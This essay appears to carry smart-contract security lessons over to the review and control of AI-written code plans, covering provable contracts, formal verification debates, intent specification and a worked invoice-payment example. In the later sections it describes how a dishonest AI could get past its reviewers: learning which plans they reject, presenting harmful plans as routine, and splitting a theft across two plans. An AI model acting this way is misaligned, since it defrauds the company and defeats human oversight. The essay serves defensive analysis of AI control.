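A proof of the seven-day rule doesn't depend on how an attack works, so it also covers attacks that nobody has thought of. But the rule doesn't prevent theft, because a thief who falsifies a balance can request a withdrawal and wait a week. The delay helps only if someone notices in time and can cancel the payment. The DAO's waiting period gave Ethereum's users time to respond, but they had to change the blockchain's rules to recover the money.

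The proof also has to cover anyone who can change the rule. If an administrator can replace the contract immediately, a thief with the administrator's key can remove the delay and withdraw everything the same day. A contract that promises seven days' notice of withdrawals must therefore delay its own upgrades by at least seven days. Similarly, Ahmadvand and colleagues note that if the attacker can lift a cap, the bound on the loss goes back to $V$, all the money at risk.

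## How far the lessons carry over to AI plans

Vitalik Buterin compared smart contracts with AI within weeks of the theft from The DAO. In a July 2016 essay, he argued that blockchain designers and AI safety researchers had much the same problem, because both had to control something complicated and clever with simple, rigid rules. A contract has to constrain everyone who might make money from it, much as the goal given to an AI has to constrain the AI. A machine told to cure cancer might kill everyone because that was the most reliable way, and if its designers ruled that out, it might freeze everyone instead. The DAO's developers likewise intended one use for their split function, but their code also allowed another.

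Buterin expected the mismatch to be worse in AI. He roughly compared blockchain design to agents with an IQ of 5 trying to control agents with an IQ of 150, and AI safety to agents with an IQ of 150 trying to control agents with an IQ of 6,000. He hoped the two fields could share partial remedies, such as delays, limited emergency powers and proofs of narrow guarantees. He thought the biggest lesson was to have separate teams build overlapping parts of a system, so that one team's mistake was less likely to get past the others.

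He was comparing a contract with an AI's goal. A code plan is more like a contract than a goal is, because it is also a program that people can read before it runs. But in most thefts from smart contracts, honest developers wrote the code and hostile strangers chose the inputs. The company that runs a code plan may instead control the inputs and have doubts about the author. The closest precedent for that situation is the 2023 takeover of Tornado Cash's voting, where the attacker wrote the proposal.

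### Smart contracts for machines

In *Provably Safe Systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) proposed extending smart contracts to physical devices. Under a "provable contract", tamper-resistant hardware inside a drone, a DNA synthesiser or a data centre would check every requested action against a formal specification, and the device would be unable to perform any action that failed. A "provable meta-contract" would control how people create and change other provable contracts, for example by setting a voting procedure.

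In proof-carrying code, which George Necula introduced in the 1990s, whoever supplies a program also supplies a proof that it follows the rules, and the recipient checks the proof before running the program. Finding a proof can be extremely hard, but checking one is mechanical, and one checker for general mathematics is only 300 lines of Python. The method is attractive for plans written by an AI because the recipient doesn't have to trust the author. Tegmark and Omohundro would let AI write the code and the proof but not the checker, and people would stay in charge of the specification, with help from AI.

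They also argue that this is the only way to be sure of controlling very capable AI, partly because a theorem by Kurt Gödel implies that a safety property with no proof must fail in some situation the axioms allow. A clever enough attacker may find that situation. But the axioms may not match the world. If they allow situations that can't occur, the failure may never arise in practice. If they leave out something that can happen, a property can have a valid proof and still fail, as could have happened with Uniswap's first version and imBTC.

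*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a wider family of such proposals and makes this dependence explicit. Its framework has a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings, and a safety specification, which describes the acceptable effects. A verifier supplies a proof that the AI meets the specification, but the proof holds only relative to the world model.

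### Dickson's objections and the replies

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) argues that these proposals promise far more than proofs can deliver. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. They proved that the software would not fail because of its own bugs, but not that the rover would land safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of the risk.

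Dickson's other objections follow from this gap between symbols and the world. Proving that a DNA sequence is harmless requires a model of its effects on the human body and detailed data to start the model from. In 2022 researchers could simulate one very simple cell for 20 minutes, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. AI might help to build such models, but Dickson expected that help to arrive too late to protect anyone. Finally, a proof about a machine doesn't show that a given physical machine is the one in the proof. Only continuous physical inspection could establish that, and a customer who uses an AI over the internet can't inspect the machine it runs on.

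One commenter replied that Dickson had attacked a stronger claim than the researchers needed. The commenter argued that a synthesiser that provably can't make certain listed pathogens would be useful, even without a proof that any possible DNA is harmless. Omohundro replied to *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that engineers don't need to verify arbitrary systems either, because they can design new ones to be easy to verify. He aimed to protect infrastructure, such as computer hardware and cryptography, against attack by AI.

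Another commenter accepted that developers might one day prove nearly everything about how their own program behaves, but doubted that they could prove it harmless to others. For example, a series of ordinary requests to a database on someone else's server might trigger an unknown bug. To rule this out, the proof would have to cover the code of every system the program might contact. Smart contract reviewers have the same difficulty with composability, even though they can download the bytecode of the other contracts. Omohundro's answer about design works for systems that one organisation builds from scratch, but it doesn't help much with a plan that has to use other people's systems.

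Proofs have become much easier to produce since this exchange. According to Hirai's *Your guide to formal verification when machines write Lean proofs* (2026), AI agents now write them in proof languages such as Lean, and the remaining difficulty is knowing whether the definitions in a proof match reality. Hirai suggests using programming languages simple enough to define in a few pages, so that people can check the match themselves. In 2024, Dickson conceded that AI would help with proving but doubted that it would help with models and specifications. The smart contract record supports him on specifications, since Balancer's pools had correct proofs, but none covered the property that mattered.

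### Turning intent into something people can check

In *Asking the Right Question*, Miranda (2026) argues that reviewers could have less to check if proofs were easy to produce. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is too long and difficult for most people to check, but the theorem is short. If a machine checks the proof, a person only has to confirm that the formal statement matches the theorem. Miranda adds that a valid proof of the wrong statement is worse than no proof.

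Fermat's theorem is an unusually favourable example. *Vitalik* (Buterin, 2026), an essay on formal verification, warns that the statement to prove is sometimes no simpler than the code. Buterin also describes failures in verified software, including a cryptographic library that produced different keys on different computers because its developers hadn't finished verifying one part. When he asked a small AI model to prove a statement, it once swapped the statement for an easier one. A reviewer who checked only that the proof was valid would have missed the swap.

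*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) shows that even a simple request can be ambiguous. "Remove duplicates" from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 could mean keeping one 2, or removing every number that appears twice, which leaves 1, 3, 4. An AI picks one meaning, and its code will look fine either way. A formal specification would make the meaning explicit, but only the user can say whether the specification is right.

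Reviewers can still test a specification to some extent by checking that it accepts correct results and rejects wrong ones. In one case, an AI wrote a specification for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common, and expert reviewers rated it as strong. It required every element of the result to be in both lists, with no repeats. An automated test then found that an empty result passes whatever the lists contain.

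Lahiri also describes TiCoder, a tool that generates several candidate programs, finds an input for which their results differ, and has the user indicate which result is right. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84%. The study was small and used short benchmark problems, but judging the result for a specific input seems easier than judging whether a whole program is right.

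Buterin made the same point in a February 2026 post. EtherWorld's *Vitalik’s New Take on Security & Human Intent* reports that he defines security as keeping a system's behaviour close to what its user intends. Even "send 1 ETH to Bob" loses much of its meaning, because the system receives an address and can't check whether it belongs to Bob. He therefore wants users to express each intention in several overlapping ways, and the system to act only when these agree. Crypto.news' *Vitalik Buterin offers new crypto security blueprint* lists spending limits, simulated transactions and approval by several keyholders among his examples. A language model could provide one more check but shouldn't decide alone.

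*Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026) proposes the most detailed scheme for AI agents. Before an agent acts, the scheme would turn a vague request into a written record of what the user wants, which evidence the agent may use, which procedure it must follow and what it has authority to do. For example, if a company asks an agent to rebook a business trip, the record might require flight data less than 15 minutes old and the current travel policy. The agent could hold a domestic fare in the same cabin if it cost at most $200 more, but would need approval for anything international. Actions that satisfy all four parts fall inside what Armesto and Kolb call a delegation envelope, and the agent can take them without asking.

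The envelope lets people approve a type of action once instead of reading every plan. But they then have to rely on the envelope's wording, which can have gaps like any other specification. Armesto and Kolb report no experiments, and they are executives at a company that develops related software.

### Where a plan should be easier to secure

A company that runs AI plans written as code can choose conditions that smart contract developers don't get. If a plan runs once on inputs that are already fixed, a reviewer has only that run to check and can test it beforehand on a copy of the company's records. Balancer's reviewers had to consider any sequence of swaps on any balances, including sequences that only an attacker would try. The company loses some of this advantage once the plan reads something that outsiders can write, such as an email or an invoice.

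The company also controls the executor, the program that carries out the plan. Smart contracts usually have to accept calls from anyone, but the executor can reject every caller except the approved plan, block services that the plan doesn't need, and hold the bank passwords without exposing them to the plan.

A plan is also easier to stop than a smart contract. Compound needed at least a week to change its code, and nobody could pause the Curve pools. A company can cancel a plan in an afternoon, without holding a vote or showing thieves where the flaw is. Outsiders usually can't read the plan, and once it has finished, a better AI model released the next year can't exploit it, though that model might exploit an old smart contract.

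### Where a plan may be harder to secure

Outside a blockchain, an executor usually can't undo a plan that fails halfway. If a plan pays six suppliers and fails on the seventh, the six payments have still gone out. A check at the end can therefore detect a problem but not reverse it, so the important checks have to come before each step. Some steps, such as releasing a chemical or sending a confidential file, can't be reversed at all.

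The executor also can't freeze the services that a plan uses. A bank or a software supplier can change its systems overnight, and the customer, unlike a blockchain user, has no public code to check for changes. A trial run on copies of these systems is reliable only where the copies match the real ones.

Reviewers of AI plans will often have little time. A smart contract may get weeks of attention from specialists before it runs for years. If an AI writes 200 plans a day and one person reads them all in an eight-hour shift, each gets less than two and a half minutes. Lahiri describes code growing faster than people's capacity to review it. Each plan is also new, so its reviewer lacks even the weak evidence of safety that a contract gains from years of use without a theft.

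Failures in AI plans may also be harder to notice. When a thief empties a smart contract, anyone can see that the money is gone. An AI plan that gives customers worse advice, or copies data to the wrong place, may look like a success for months.

The biggest difference between smart contracts and AI plans is who writes them. After the theft from The DAO, Buterin listed deliberate bugs separately from accidental ones and asked how users could know that a well-liked team hadn't left itself a way to take the funds. An AI that wanted to mislead its reviewers could write many plans, learn which ones they rejected, and describe a harmful plan as routine.

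How much this matters depends on what people do when they catch a harmful plan. Suppose reviewers catch 95% of harmful plans, each independently of the others, and a dishonest AI submits one a day for 30 days. If they simply reject the ones they catch, the chance that at least one gets through is

$$1-0.95^{30}\approx 79\%.$$

If reviewers stop using the AI the first time they catch it submitting a harmful plan, there is a 5% chance that any harmful plan gets through, because the first one would have to go undetected. In practice, a deliberate omission can look just like an honest mistake, and a company that stopped using an AI after every mistake would soon have none left to use. Reviewers therefore need a way to investigate suspicious plans, not just send them back for correction.

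### Ten lines that pay invoices

Suppose an accountant asks an AI to pay the supplier invoices due by the end of March, up to a total of $50,000. The AI submits this code plan:

```
1   paid = 0
2   for inv in inbox.invoices(due_by = "31 March"):
3       order = orders.find(inv.order_id)
4       if order is missing or inv.amount != order.amount:
5           report(inv); continue
6       if paid + inv.amount > 50000:
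7           report(inv); stop
8       account = directory.bank_account(order.supplier)
9       bank.pay(account, inv.amount)
10      paid = paid + inv.amount
```

The plan matches each invoice to an order, reports unmatched invoices to the accountant, and pays the rest into the bank accounts listed in the company's directory. It is easy to prove that a complete run never pays more than $50,000, because the running total starts at zero and line 6 stops the plan before any payment that would take the total over that limit.

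**A missing requirement.** One supplier sends an invoice for $4,000 and later a reminder with a new invoice number. Both quote the same order and the right amount, so the plan pays $8,000. Every line does what it appears to do, and the proof about the limit is still correct. The accountant also wanted the company to pay for each order only once, but didn't say so because it seemed obvious. In symbols, for every order $o$,

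$$\text{total paid for } o \;\leq\; \text{amount of } o.$$

A trial run on a copy of the inbox would catch this if it listed the proposed payments by order, because the same order would appear twice. But the reminder might arrive after the trial. The executor could catch the problem more reliably by keeping its own record of payments and refusing any that would break the rule. This record would also help if the plan crashed halfway and someone restarted it, because `paid` would go back to zero and the plan would start paying the same invoices again. The executor should record each payment before it sends the money, for the same reason that The DAO should have cancelled tokens before paying.

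Someone still has to think of the rule. TiCoder's method could help if one version of the plan paid the reminder and another didn't, because the accountant would then get a direct question about the reminder.

**A dependency can change after approval.** The accountant approves the plan on Monday. That night, a fraudster persuades a colleague to replace a supplier's bank details in the directory. When the plan runs on Tuesday, line 8 looks up the supplier's details and gets the fraudster's account. Comparing hashes of the plan wouldn't reveal the swap, because the plan itself hasn't changed.

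The accountant could approve the code together with a list of the accounts and amounts from the trial run. The executor would then compare each payment with the list just before making it and ask a person about any difference. A rule that data must be fresh, like the one in the travel example, wouldn't help, because the newest entry is the false one. The comparison would also delay payment to a supplier that really had changed banks, but a phone call to a known number would settle that. If the fraudster had acted before Monday, the false account would already have been on the approved list, so the accountant should also compare the list with earlier payments.

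**Two plans conflict.** The company has $80,000 in the bank and wants to keep at least $20,000 there. Someone else has approved a payroll plan that pays $45,000 on the same day.

| Plans that run | Payments due | Balance if all go through |
|---|---|---|
| Invoices only | $50,000 | $30,000 |
| Payroll only | $45,000 | $35,000 |
| Both | $95,000 | −$15,000 |

Each plan is safe alone, and each reviewer was right about the plan they read. Adding a balance check to the start of each plan might not be enough, because both could read $80,000 before either had paid anything, much as Lendf.Me relied on an out-of-date balance. If the executor runs the plans one at a time and checks the balance before each payment, the company keeps its reserve, but it may not be able to pay its staff.

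The best time to catch this is at approval. Let $B$ be the balance, $R$ the reserve and $c_i$ the most that plan $i$ can spend. The executor accepts a new plan only if

$$\sum_i c_i \;\leq\; B-R.$$

Here the left side would be $95,000 and the right side is $60,000, so the executor rejects whichever plan comes second, which gives someone time to decide which payments can wait. If the inequality holds and nothing else draws on the account, the plans can run in any order without breaking the reserve, so nobody has to examine them in pairs. In a discussion of *Provably Safe AI*, Omohundro similarly proposed that provable contracts could jointly limit what several parties do.

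Money is the easy case because amounts can be added together. But a third plan might merge duplicate entries in the supplier directory while the invoice plan is reading it, and then line 8 could return the wrong supplier's account. To prevent this, the executor would need to know what each plan reads and changes, and delay any plan that would change something another plan was using.

A dishonest AI could also split a theft between two plans. The first adds a new supplier and an order for office chairs, and the second pays the invoice. Both look ordinary and stay within the budget. Armesto and Kolb point out that an institution may let someone draft and approve payments, but not do both for the same payment. A similar rule would work here. The executor could refuse to pay for any order that the same AI had created, unless a person had confirmed that the goods arrived.

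### What the contract record can support

Smart contract exploits are good evidence about faults that work the same way in AI plans. The proof of the $50,000 limit covers only that limit, just as Balancer's proofs covered only the properties they addressed. The directory problem resembles the one at Tornado Cash, where people approved a reference to something that could still change. These lessons depend on how review and approval work, so they would also apply to plans written by an honest human.

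The statistics on these exploits don't carry over to AI plans in the same way. Thieves chose contracts for the money in them, so the share of audited contracts they robbed doesn't estimate how often approved plans will go wrong. Losses in dollars also don't measure physical harm.

There is little evidence about dishonest authors. Tornado Cash's voters approved two malicious proposals, but attempts that voters rejected would have attracted much less attention. The voters were also mostly volunteers, and they weren't reading dozens of proposals a day from the same author. Any lesson from these cases about an AI that sets out to deceive its reviewers is therefore mostly analogy.

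Companies could collect better evidence themselves by planting faults in a sample of real plans, including some faults that an AI wrote to get past review, and counting how many the reviewers catch in the time they normally have. The TiCoder study measured something similar for honest mistakes in short programs. A test of plans would also need to include changes made after approval and conflicts between plans, because a reviewer who reads one plan at a time could find every fault in its text and still miss both.
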